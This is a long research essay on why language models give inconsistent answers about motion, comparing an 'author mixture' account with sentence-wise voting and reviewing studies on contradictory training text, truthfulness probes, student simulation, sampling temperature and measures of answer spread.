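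Evidence from natural text is thin and concerns single claims. Betz and Richardson cite Shwartz and Choi (2020), who argued that language models reproduce reporting frequencies well for common judgments but are systematically biased for rare ones. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) collected real questions whose answers are disputed or change over time, assuming that the training text contains conflicting answers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports that models were less certain about disputed facts than about settled ones. It found only two notable earlier studies of conflicts that come from the training text itself. Both voting and the author mixture predict lower certainty about disputed facts.

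*Layer of Truth* (2025) uses a more direct design, further training an existing model on statements of which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% are false and measuring which of two competing continuations the model prefers. This can show whether confidence follows the share of texts that assert something, but not whether the confidences in linked claims clash, because each fact is scored separately. The share may not be the only factor, since models tend to prefer the correct answer when their training text contains contradictory ones, according to *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026).

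I know of no experiment that does for natural text what Betz and Richardson did for rankings. Such an experiment would control the writers' beliefs about several linked claims, then check the model's answers for the contradictions expected from a vote on each sentence.

### What separates voting from the author mixture

The two accounts give the same probability to any sentence that comes first in its text. Under the author mixture, that probability is the total weight of the authors who assert the sentence, which is also its vote share. Betz and Richardson's main experiment tested one sentence at a time with nothing before it, so its results fit both accounts equally well.

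The predictions differ once the text contains earlier claims. The table gives the probability that the model accepts C, "a forward force acts on the puck", if the three authors have equal weight and always follow their beliefs.

| Already in the text | C under voting | C under the author mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1/3 | 1 |
| A and not B | 1/3 | 0 |

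Under the mixture, accepting A rules out the Aristotelian, and accepting B as well leaves only the impetus author.

In the 2023 follow-up, Betz and Richardson put the premises of an argument in front of its conclusion and found that the model's confidence in the conclusion nearly always rose. It came close to 1 unless the model had firmly rejected the conclusion beforehand. The mixture predicts this rise, since an author who asserts the premises also believes the conclusion, but strict voting does not. The mixture can also explain the exceptions, because a conclusion that every author rejects has premises that no author would have written together. But the models could have learned from the many arguments in the texts how to draw conclusions, without tracking authors. Andreas's network, which did track its authors, is better evidence on that point.

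Voting theory shows why following one author helps. Under some mild conditions, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule that decides linked claims one by one can guarantee consistent verdicts only if it is a dictatorship, meaning it always copies the same voter. The author mixture amounts to a dictatorship within each text, because it follows one author throughout.

We can therefore distinguish the two accounts by how often answers within one text contradict each other. With the three authors above, both accounts predict that three answers from separate contexts will contradict each other about 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). Within one text, the voting account still predicts about 30%, while the mixture account predicts zero.

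If authors slip 10% of the time, as in the earlier worked example, the rates within one text are 25% for voting and 8% for the mixture, and a few hundred texts would be enough to tell them apart. If authors slip 40% of the time, the rates are 15% and 14%, which are too close to distinguish in a practical test.

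## Checking that the correct account is in the model

The author mixture and sentence-wise voting both require the model to have learned the Newtonian account as well as the impetus one. Inconsistent answers can't show that it has. Relevant evidence comes from studies of what models learn from contradictory text, whether they track which authors are reliable, and whether they can answer as a particular kind of believer when asked.

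### What training does with contradictory solutions

Networks trained on contradictory text can slightly favour the correct answer, but only against some kinds of error. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the errors were random, so 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, the wrong solutions to a given type of problem all followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

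A network that only reproduced the frequencies in this text would split its probability evenly between correct and wrong solutions. To see whether the networks did better than 50%, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution the error generator could have written for a problem, then calculated the correct solution's share of the combined probability of the correct and wrong solutions.

| Size of network (adjustable numbers) | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against one false rule |
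|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these networks favoured the correct solutions, and only against random errors. A second set of problems gave almost the same figure at that size, 59.4%. Small networks spread probability over wrong solutions that never occurred in training, so the very low shares at the top of the table don't show a preference for errors. When Krestnikov trained the smallest size on similar problems without any errors, the correct solutions still got only 64%.

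Against the consistent false rule, no network in the table did better than 50%. The small shortfall arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter on average. A shorter text tends to get more probability because the model multiplies fewer numbers below 1. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. Networks of up to 3.08 billion parameters, tested on new problems, gave the correct solutions 55 to 57% against random errors and 49 to 51% against a false rule.

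The usual way of scoring such experiments makes the preference for truth look much bigger. It compares the correct solution with a single wrong one and counts how often the correct one is more probable. The 86-million network scored 87.4% on this pairwise measure. But suppose a problem has ten possible wrong solutions and the network can't predict which one will appear, so it gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one. The correct solution then wins every comparison, although the wrong solutions are equally probable in total. When Krestnikov raised the number of false rules from one to ten, the pairwise score rose from 47% to 90%, while the correct share fell from 48% to 39%. The first version of the paper used a jump of this kind as its main argument, which Krestnikov withdrew.

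Anyone who scores a physics question by whether the correct option is the most likely one can make the same mistake. If the model spreads the rest of its probability over four wrong options, the correct option can come first with well under half of the total.

The impetus belief in physics is more like a false rule than a slip, because it gives the same sort of wrong answer about balls, pucks and arrows. Krestnikov's results suggest that training on contradictory text would leave such a consistent error in place while weakening careless errors somewhat. The belief's strength would also depend on how common it is. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the network preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, in 90%. The pairwise score is reliable here because there is only one false rule. Random errors stayed at a disadvantage even when they were four times as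 common as correct solutions, which then held 36% against a baseline of 20%.

People don't apply real misconceptions every time, as Halloun and Hestenes found with their students. One of Krestnikov's conditions comes closer to this. In it, the wrong answer was off by one of ten amounts, determined by the last digit of a number in the problem. Networks could learn this pattern, and the correct share fell to between 43% and 45%, below the baseline. It is unclear whether the networks had moved towards the wrong answers or were only less sure of the right ones, and the correct solution still beat the particular wrong one that the text would have used. Still, a belief that people apply to crates but seldom to pucks may persist through training if a network can learn the pattern.

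The one exception was a false rule that made only the first multiplication in a solution wrong and left the rest correct. It did worse than the correct rule, with the correct share at 55.6% in the 86-million network. Krestnikov doesn't know which properties of a rule determine whether it does worse.

These experiments make it plausible that a model trained on text by physicists and impetus believers contains both accounts, but they can't show that any particular model contains Newton's. Their training data included a correct solution to every problem, whereas nobody knows how often text on the web is right about crates. A model can also give the correct account a fair share of the probability without being competent at solving problems. The 86-million-parameter networks solved about half of new problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a false rule, and no network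 at any of the four sizes in the table ever got the multi-step arithmetic right. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

### Telling reliable authors from unreliable ones

A model that contains both accounts could keep them apart by tracking what sort of author holds each. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models do this through a truthful persona. No author is right about everything, so to distinguish truth from falsehood in general, a model has to connect authors who are right about different things. They thought that such authors might share habits, such as a formal style, which would let the model group them.

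Joshi and colleagues first tested Alpaca, an early assistant model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. They trained a probe on the model's internal state after it had read a question but before it had written anything. The probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, modestly better than guessing. (F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.) Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe picked up the question's style or a false assumption in it, so it may have detected trick questions as much as types of author.

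The researchers then trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated topics. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. When they trained it on false answers instead, truthful answers fell to 10%. A general shift towards one kind of author explains the rise, since facts about blood types don't help answer questions about the climate. Practice at answering questions doesn't explain it, because training on ordinary trivia questions produced no improvement.

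Joshi and colleagues point out that many of the test questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often correct, so a model that had learned to contradict the question would also have improved. On a separate collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that a model can be pushed towards an untruthful persona is therefore stronger than the evidence for a truthful persona that works on all kinds of questions.

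The clearest result came from an arithmetic experiment. Joshi and colleagues invented operators that each had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that combining 3 and 2 gives 5, while some simulated authors treat it as subtraction and get 1. The researchers trained a small transformer on equations labelled by author. In one version of the text, some authors were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. In the other, each author was right about some operators and wrong about others, with little overlap between authors in which operators they got right.

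They then asked the network how authors would answer questions about an operator that had never appeared in those authors' equations. When the training text contained a reliable group, the network gave true answers for a reliable author and false ones for an unreliable author. Without such a group, it gave mostly false answers even for the author with the best record, because the most similar author in the training text had been wrong about that operator. So a network can extend an author's reliability to a new topic, but only if reliability carries over from topic to topic in the training text.

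Probes on the network whose training data included a reliable group recovered both the true and the false answer to an equation, whichever author the equation named. They were 79% to 100% accurate, compared with less than 50% for the answer to an unrelated operation. So the network contained the correct result while it was preparing a wrong one, as the author mixture requires for the Newtonian account. But the equations named their authors, and the two meanings were equally easy to compute, whereas Newton's account of the crate is probably harder to learn than "the push must win".

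### How a sense of truth can arise without a style to go by

A formal style is a poor guide to truth, and a model may not need to rely on it. Researchers have repeatedly found that a simple boundary through a language model's internal states separates true statements from false ones across many subjects. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that training could produce this boundary because true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. A model that can tell whether the last statement was true can then predict the next one better.

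One test used text in which every example named two countries, each followed by a capital. Either both capitals were correct or both were random. A small transformer memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 training steps, but its internal state began to separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500. Around then, it also stopped assigning high probability to the correct second capital when the first had been wrong.

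Ravfogel and colleagues traced how this works in a simplified version of the network. After "the capital of France is Paris", the capital in the network's memory and the capital in the text largely cancel out, leaving a small internal signal. After "the capital of France is Rome", they don't cancel, and the signal is large. Transformers rescale such signals to a standard size at regular points. Rescaling a small signal amplifies the network's prediction for the next capital, so the prediction is confident after "Paris" and much flatter after "Rome". This mechanism compares the text with what the network has memorised, so the memorising has to come first.

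The same thing happened when they trained small transformers on ordinary English sentences arranged in this way. In Llama-3-8B, which Meta had trained on natural text, two false sentences in the context cut the probability of the correct next fact to less than a quarter of what it was after true sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues then shifted the model's internal state from the "false" side of the boundary towards the "true" side, which tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

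Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels normally record whether an event happened according to the text, so an article that correctly denies two rumours counts as a cluster of falsehoods. The result is therefore little evidence that unreliable authors cause the clustering.

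The bigger difficulty for physics is that the "true" capital in these experiments is the one that the training text usually gives. If most authors who mention crates write that the push has to exceed the friction, a network of this kind would treat that claim as true and the textbook as unreliable. The false statements were also random, like the errors that models come to disfavor in Krestnikov's experiments. Neither Joshi and colleagues nor Ravfogel and colleagues tested a false account of the world that is coherent in the way the impetus belief is.

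A probe may also be more accurate than a model's direct answers because of how the probe was trained, so the gap alone does not show that the model has hidden knowledge. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared two older models' direct answers with what probes read from their internal states. On one set of claims, GPT-J was right 50.4% of the time when asked directly, while a probe that had learned from many labelled examples, as the model had not, was right 71.0% of the time. After extra training on correct answers, the smaller model did better than its probe on two of three sets when asked directly. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only for one set, where the probe also made many mistakes.

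An accurate probe shows only that the information can be extracted, and the model may not use it. Shifting the state of Llama-3-8B gives stronger evidence that the model uses the information, because the shift changed its predictions.

### Answering as each believer on request

Researchers can ask a model to write as a Newtonian, or as someone with a misconception, without access to its internals. Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023) did this with the Force Concept Inventory and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*. Naming a kind of person barely changed the model's score. It scored about 24 out of 30 when asked to answer as a tenth-grade pupil or an engineering student, and about 25 with no role, although real engineering students did far worse.

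When the prompt described a particular misconception and asked for the perspective of a person who held it, scores for most misconceptions dropped considerably, in some cases below chance. One question concerns a ball that someone is whirling in a horizontal circle on a string when the string breaks. Asked to answer as a believer in impetus, ChatGPT wrote that such a person might expect the ball to continue round the circle until its impetus ran out. It then added that the correct path is a straight line and derived this from Newton's first law.

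The model gave both accounts in that answer and attributed each to the right kind of person. But someone who believes in impetus would not have added the correction. The answer reads like a physics teacher's description of a common mistake, and teachers have been writing about this test since 1992. So it is good evidence that the model had learned the Newtonian account of this question, but weaker evidence that it could write as an impetus believer.

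Some of the imitations also seem crude. When the model imitated a student who believes that the stronger of two colliding objects exerts the larger force, it got almost every question in the test wrong, though only a handful concern such pairs of forces. It seems to have imitated a student who is bad at physics in general. Kieser and colleagues checked the model's reasoning for only two of the misconceptions.

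People who build simulated pupils, for training teachers or testing tutoring software, tend to have the opposite problem, which is that the model keeps giving the correct account. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the competence paradox. A model that knows a subject well cannot easily write as someone who doesn't, because its knowledge is not stored in a separate part that a prompt can turn off. *StudentSim* (2026) lists other faults, including that simulated students solve different proportions of problems from real ones and make different kinds of errors, and that teachers find them too attentive and inconsistent from one reply to the next.

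In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) measured how easily models give up a misconception they are simulating. Seven models played pupils who had made errors such as calculating 82 − 25 as 63 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The simulated pupils then received feedback that addressed the actual misconception, addressed a different one, or said only that the answer was wrong. A real pupil should mostly need the first kind to correct the answer. Llama-3.3-70B corrected its answer 91% of the time after feedback on the actual misconception, 89% after feedback on a different one, and 73% after being told only that it was wrong. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the three figures were between 92% and 94%.

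Instead of maintaining the misconception, the models took any criticism as a cue to solve the problem correctly. This may be partly because the prompt gave them the wrong answer without the misconception behind it. The gap between the rate after relevant feedback and the average rate after the other two kinds of feedback was close to zero at first, but further training improved it by as much as 0.56.

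In longer conversations, models playing a character are more likely to show knowledge the character should lack. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied transcripts in which teachers practised on simulated primary-school pupils, each with a written profile of what the pupil knew and misunderstood. In a science lesson about a mystery substance, 55% of the departures from the profile were cases of the pupil showing knowledge it should not have had. Xu and colleagues then replayed teacher questions that had led to such lapses. GPT-5.3-chat, the model behind the original pupil, lapsed again 22% of the time when given only a question from the science lesson, and between 33% and 47% of the time when it was also given the earlier conversation. More capable models lapsed less, but extra reasoning before answering did not help in conversations.

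This goes against a simple reading of the author mixture, under which the model should commit more firmly to a pupil the longer that pupil talks. Xu and colleagues suggest that the need to answer the teacher competes with the need to stay in character. Another possible explanation is that teacher-pupil dialogues in the training text usually end with the pupil understanding, in which case a model whose pupil suddenly gets it right is imitating them faithfully.

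Simulations do capture some features of students as a group. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models answer 631 questions from a US national mathematics test as pupils of four ability levels. The simulated pass rates correlated with the real ones at up to 0.82. The best simulations came from models that were weaker at mathematics, which fits the competence paradox. But weakness can't be the only reason, because Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-27B answered similar shares of the questions correctly (81% and 83%), yet their correlations for eighth-graders were 0.44 and 0.72.

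A model that returns to the right answer after irrelevant feedback must be able to get it without help from the feedback, which is useful evidence that the correct account is in the model. But these tests mostly concern school arithmetic, so anyone with inconsistent answers about motion should run the check on the model that produced them. They can ask about the ball, the puck and the crate in fresh contexts, first for the answer that follows from Newton's laws and then for the answer an impetus believer would give. Changing the details of each situation makes memorised text from the inventory less of a help. Kieser and colleagues report that Kortemeyer did this with one inventory question on an earlier ChatGPT, which still answered correctly.

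If the model doesn't give Newtonian answers even after several differently worded requests, the mixture explanation probably doesn't fit that model. If it does give them, the evidence is weaker, because naming Newton in the request may bring out textbook phrases that the model would not otherwise connect with a crate.

### Whether imitating a Newtonian is enough

A sceptic can accept these results and still object that imitating somebody who understands motion is different from understanding it. *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, a forum post, makes a similar objection by comparing a language model to an improvising actor, who plays a physics student when given a physics problem and a slightly different character when the conversation turns to heat. The post grants that correct answers require some stored information about the subject, and that people also switch between models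 of the world, as a biologist does who thinks about hormones without working through the chemistry. But people mostly know which model of the world they are using and when it applies. The post claims that language models switch without this understanding and so mix up fact and fiction.

One commenter, a physicist, could not tell whether the post was denying that language models have a world model. The commenter pointed out that GPT-3.5 had answered the post's example question about a flying ball from the Harry Potter books while making clear that the ball was fictional. The commenter thought false answers were better explained by post-training that rewards a confident attempt over "I don't know". The post's author replied that a language model contains models of the world, but that they are "a bunch of fragments" and not a single coherent model. The author also agreed that the idea of a model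 playing characters doesn't explain everything.

That reply is incompatible with the strongest form of the objection, because if the fragments include a correct account of the rising ball, the model is not just putting together sentences that sound right. Requiring one coherent model is also a high standard, and the post's assumption that people meet it is generous. Most of Halloun and Hestenes's students did not, and few people would conclude that they had no ideas about how things move.

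The comparison with an actor is weaker when the situations are new. An actor who plays a surgeon speaks lines that somebody else wrote, but a model has no such lines when it predicts what a Newtonian would write about a situation nobody has described. To get the answer right regularly, it has to do something equivalent to applying Newton's rule. For new situations, a sufficiently good imitation of a Newtonian is therefore an account of motion, at least as far as its answers are concerned. The strength of this argument depends on how new the situations are. Krestnikov's networks solved some problems that were not in their training text, and those of Joshi and colleagues extended an author's habits to an operator that the author had never used, but these were small networks working on formal tasks. Kieser and colleagues used a published test, where memorised answers are hardest to rule out.

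The remaining disagreement is about how much each account covers. A model might contain one Newtonian account of the ball, the puck and the crate, or it might contain a correct rule for balls, another for pucks and nothing reliable for crates. Asking for the Newtonian answer to each question can reveal that a reliable rule for crates is missing. It can't distinguish a single account from three separate correct rules, because both would give the right answer every time.

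## Reading the spread of repeated answers to one question

Asking for the Newtonian answer shows what a model can do on request. Most people ask plain questions, and if they repeat one they get a spread of answers. Suppose we ask "Does a puck on frictionless ice slow down after the hit?" in 100 fresh contexts, and get 58 Newtonian answers ("no") and 42 impetus answers ("yes, the force of the hit wears out"). Very different models could produce this split:

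- A model with several belief systems. This is the earlier worked example, with a weight of 0.6 on a Newtonian author and 0.4 on an impetus author, each of whom slips 10% of the time.
- A model that behaves like one uncertain answerer. It follows a single author, who half remembers a physics lesson and says "no" 58% of the time.
- A model with one belief and a lot of noise. It has only the Newtonian account, but in 84% of draws something unrelated to physics, such as an unlucky first word, decides the answer, which is then equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The other 16% plus half of 84% makes 58%.

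A model that had learned only phrases about pucks could do the same, if the "no" phrases were slightly more common.

Because every draw starts in a fresh context, each answer is Newtonian with probability 0.58, regardless of previous answers. This holds for all of these models, so they are equally likely to produce any given list of 100 answers. Collecting 10,000 answers would estimate this probability more precisely but would not help tell the models apart.

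### Variance between authors and within them

If a Newtonian answer scores 1 and an impetus answer 0, the variance of the answers (their average squared distance from the mean) is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244. The law of total variance splits this number in two:

variance of answers = variance between authors' averages + average variance within each author's answers

In the first model, the Newtonian author averages 0.9 and the impetus author 0.1, and their weighted average is 0.58. The variance between them is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.58)² + 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.58)² = 0.154. Each author's own answers have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090. So about 63% of the spread comes from the authors' disagreement and the rest from their slips.

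The uncertain answerer and the noisy Newtonian are each a single author, so in both cases the whole variance of 0.244 lies within one author. If instead 58% of the weight were on Newtonians and 42% on impetus believers, and all of them always answered according to their beliefs, the whole 0.244 would lie between authors.

This calculation requires knowing which author is behind each answer, which nobody can observe. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same law to tests with many questions, where part of the variance lies between questions and part within the repeated answers to each one. Testers can measure both parts because they know which question produced each answer. The 100 answers about the puck have no author labels, so they fit every split equally well, from all the variance lying between authors to all of it lying within them. Any between-author share reported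 from a single question is therefore an assumption. Estimating the share requires at least two answers by the same author, so the tests in the next section use linked questions in one context.

### What temperature does to the split

The numbers so far assume a temperature of 1, at which the program draws each word with exactly the probability that the model gives it. At any other temperature T, it first rescales the probabilities. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give the formula, which in the notation used here is:

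new probability of a word = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all possible words)

If the model must answer the puck question in one word, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities, and the Newtonian share becomes 0.58² / (0.58² + 0.42²) = 0.66. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely word approaches 1. The table compares this model with one that gives the Newtonian answer 90% of the time.

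| Temperature | Newtonian share, starting from 58% | Newtonian share, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 61% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

At temperature zero both models always give the majority answer, so they look identical, even though one of them would answer "yes" to the puck question 42% of the time at temperature 1. A stable answer at low temperature therefore does not show that a model has a single belief.

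Miller advises testers not to lower the temperature to make scores less noisy. In one of Miller's examples, a model takes a true/false test on which its chance of being right varies evenly from one third to 1 across the questions, so its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and otherwise always gets it wrong. Its average rises to 75%, although it has learned nothing.

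Lowering the temperature removes the answers of the smaller group of authors along with the authors' slips, because the formula applies to the model's final probabilities, in which the authors are already averaged together. If the formula applied to each author separately, a lower temperature would remove the slips and leave the disagreement visible. At temperature zero, each author would then always answer by their own belief, and 60% of answers would be Newtonian.

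For one-word answers, the formula also works in reverse, so a 90% share at temperature 0.7 corresponds to 82% at temperature 1. Reganova and Steinbach (2024), in *Testing Uncertainty of Large Language Models for Physics Knowledge and Reasoning*, asked four older models 823 multiple-choice physics questions 20 times each, with single-letter replies at temperature 0.7. The spreads they observed are therefore narrower than the models' own probabilities would give. Converting the shares to temperature 1 can't recover an option that never came up in the 20 draws.

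### Longer answers

Temperature affects longer answers differently from one-word answers because the program rescales the probabilities one word at a time. Suppose the model answers the puck question in full sentences. Its Newtonian answers open with "No" (30% of all answers) or "It", as in "It keeps its speed" (28%), while all its impetus answers open with "Yes" (42%). At temperature 0.5, the Newtonian share falls from 58% to 49%. At zero, every answer opens with "Yes", the most common first word, and goes on to give the minority view that the force of the hit wears out.

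Sharpening word by word also doesn't account for what is likely to follow each word. Karan and Du prove that low-temperature sampling is not equivalent to favouring the most likely whole answers, and they call the belief that it is a common misconception. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two-token answers. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 puts 30.8% of the probability on answers that begin with a token whose continuations are all uncertain. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling once would put only 21.3% on them.

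The share of impetus answers at a low temperature depends partly on phrasing, and for long answers the simple formula can't convert it to the share at temperature 1.

### When the majority vote helps

A vote among authors can be better than any single author. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained three transformers on the moves from about a billion games played on an online chess site, one on games by players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. The models never saw the ratings or the rules. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against a chess engine. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, better than anyone whose games they had learned from.

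The proof starts from an ideal model that averages its experts' probabilities. Sampling from this model at temperature 1 is equivalent to having a randomly picked expert supply the move in each position, so its average result is the average of the experts' results, which can't be higher than the best expert's. At temperature zero, the model always plays the move with the highest average probability, which amounts to a majority vote. The model beats its best expert at sufficiently low temperatures if and only if this vote does.

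Whether the majority vote outperforms the experts depends on how their errors are distributed. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does for a single expert who sometimes moves at random, and for several experts who each play well in some positions and at random in the rest. In both cases, the mistakes are spread over many moves, while good play repeatedly picks the same ones. The model trained on the weakest players behaved similarly. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its share of best moves from 22.6% to 29.6%, and most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions.

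The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because stronger players vary less, so their errors scatter less. Of the three sets of games, that one had the least varied moves, but the team could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, and three models are a small sample.

Wrong answers to physics questions cluster around shared misconceptions, and a low temperature amplifies a misconception that most authors share. Suppose that 35% of authors know the right answer to a question and 65% don't. If the 65% divide equally among five different wrong answers, each wrong answer has 13%, and the model's one-word answer is right 59% of the time at temperature 0.5 and always at zero. If the 65% all hold the impetus belief, the model's answer is right 22% of the time at 0.5 and never at zero.

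In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of scattered errors using text about invented people and places. Each of 100 simulated experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but was only about as accurate as the individual experts at temperature 1. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share the same misconceptions, so a majority vote can't always help.

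They also say that a model can still do better than its sources if people write more about the subjects they know. The model could therefore get the puck question right if physics teachers write most of the text about frictionless ice. The answer also depends on context. Karvonen's chess model kept playing weakly after a weak opening, so the answer at temperature zero is probably the most common one among authors who fit the text so far.

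A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly without a low sampling temperature. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined errors that models repeat, word for word or in substance, across many random draws. It found that these errors do not become rarer as models get larger, and sometimes become more common.

### Measuring the spread by meaning

"No, it keeps its speed" and "The puck never slows down" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a standard way to group such answers. They draw ten answers at temperature 1 and have another language model judge whether the answers in a pair entail each other. Answers that do go into one group. Semantic entropy is the sum of −p × ln p over the groups, where p is a group's share of the probability. In the simpler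 version, p is the group's share of the ten answers.

If all answers fall into one group, the entropy is zero. For our split of 58 and 42, it is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. All the models listed at the start of this section have this entropy.

Farquhar and colleagues built the measure to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher entropy score than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% when they measured the spread of exact wordings. They set aside consistent errors that a model learns from common misconceptions, since those produce no spread. They also don't distinguish uncertainty caused by missing knowledge from uncertainty in the data itself.

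That last limitation matters for the author mixture. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge, but a model that contains both accounts of the puck and switches between them would have high semantic entropy without lacking the Newtonian account. The measure can show that the answers to a question are unstable, but we need other evidence, such as the requests for a Newtonian answer described earlier, to tell whether ignorance is the cause.

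### Splitting errors into bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models fail in consistent or inconsistent ways. They drew at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into bias² and variance. Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. They measured incoherence as the fraction of the error that is variance.

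They calculated this split in several ways, including with squared distances. For the puck, with the Newtonian answer as the target of 1, the average squared error is 0.42. The squared bias is (1 − 0.58)² = 0.176 and the variance is 0.244, so the incoherence is 0.244 / 0.42 = 0.58.

For any question with two possible answers, incoherence equals the share of right answers, p, because the variance is p(1 − p), the error is 1 − p, and incoherence is their ratio. A model that gets the puck right 90% of the time therefore has an incoherence of 0.9 on that question, and looks worse than one that gets it right 58% of the time. Hägele and colleagues point out that the measure describes the kind of errors a model makes and not how many it makes, but the word "incoherence" could be taken to mean the number of errors.

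Their main version uses logarithms and has a similar problem. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues ran the published code on invented answers in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026). A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the highest possible incoherence, while a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. When the most common answer is right, this version counts almost all the error as variance, so our model with 58 Newtonian answers would score about 1.

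The problem affects the conclusion by Hägele and colleagues that larger models often become more incoherent on the hardest questions, a trend they called noisy. Graham and colleagues remeasured three model families with four other statistics, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The other main finding by Hägele and colleagues is that variance makes up a larger share of the error when models reason for longer. This held across all the tasks and leading models they tested, but it uses the same kind of ratio.

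For the puck, the more basic difficulty is that the variance of 0.244 includes 0.154 from differences between authors in the mixture. The author mixture predicts a high incoherence score even if each author is coherent. The split also requires a known right answer, but measuring how often two fresh answers disagree (49% in the worked example) does not.

### How to collect the answers

The first step is to keep the wording the same each time, including any instructions before the question, and to check that it has only one reasonable reading. Graham and colleagues point out that a perfectly coherent model may give conflicting answers to an ambiguous question. The crate question is ambiguous because getting a crate moving takes a push greater than friction, so "yes" is correct if the question is read as being about the start of the motion. Adding "The crate is already moving at constant speed"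 removes that reading.

Graham and colleagues also warn that a model forced to choose between two options may choose almost at random if it has no reason to prefer either. They describe an experiment in which GPT-4o had to choose between saving people from different countries. When it was also given a neutral option, it chose that every time. A physics question should therefore allow "it depends" as an answer.

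The next decision is how many answers to draw. Miller gives the standard error of a share p as √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of draws, and a 95% range extends about two standard errors to either side.

| Draws | Standard error of a 58% share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 36% to 80% |
| 30 | 9 points | 40% to 76% |
| 100 | 5 points | 48% to 68% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 53% to 63% |

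Even 100 draws leave some doubt about whether most of the model's answers are Newtonian, and it takes about 150 to settle it. Small samples also miss rare answers. If the model gives an impetus answer 5% of the time, a sample of 20 draws has a 36% chance of containing none. If the service reveals the model's probabilities and the answer is one word, we can read off the 0.58 without sampling, as Miller recommends. These numbers apply only to this question, so a hundred answers about the puck count as one observation about the model's physics.

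The record should include the temperature, which should be 1 if the aim is to see the whole spread, and any other setting that restricts sampling. For example, Farquhar and colleagues used a common setting that keeps only the most likely words needed to reach 90% of the probability. If a model's one-word answer is "no" with probability 0.92, this setting removes "yes".

Whoever groups the answers needs to decide in advance what counts as the same belief. Grouping by strict entailment can split answers too finely. Farquhar and colleagues' method separated answers that dated a television launch to 1998 from answers that gave the exact day, and so treated the model as uncertain. It might also separate "only gravity" from "gravity and a little air resistance", which are both Newtonian answers about the rising ball. For the puck, the reason matters more than the "yes" or "no", because someone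 who answers "yes, the air slows it a little" may still be reasoning as a Newtonian. Answers that contradict themselves, or explain the impetus belief in order to correct it, need groups of their own.

Finally, some of the spread may not come from sampling. At temperature zero the model makes no random choices, so if repeated answers still differ, the likely cause is hardware. Computers round their sums, and the rounding can vary with how a server batches requests, which is enough to change the word the model picks when two are nearly tied. In a multiple-choice test, the order of the options can matter too. Shuffling them and recording each order will show whether the model chooses the impetus distractor more often as option A than as option D.

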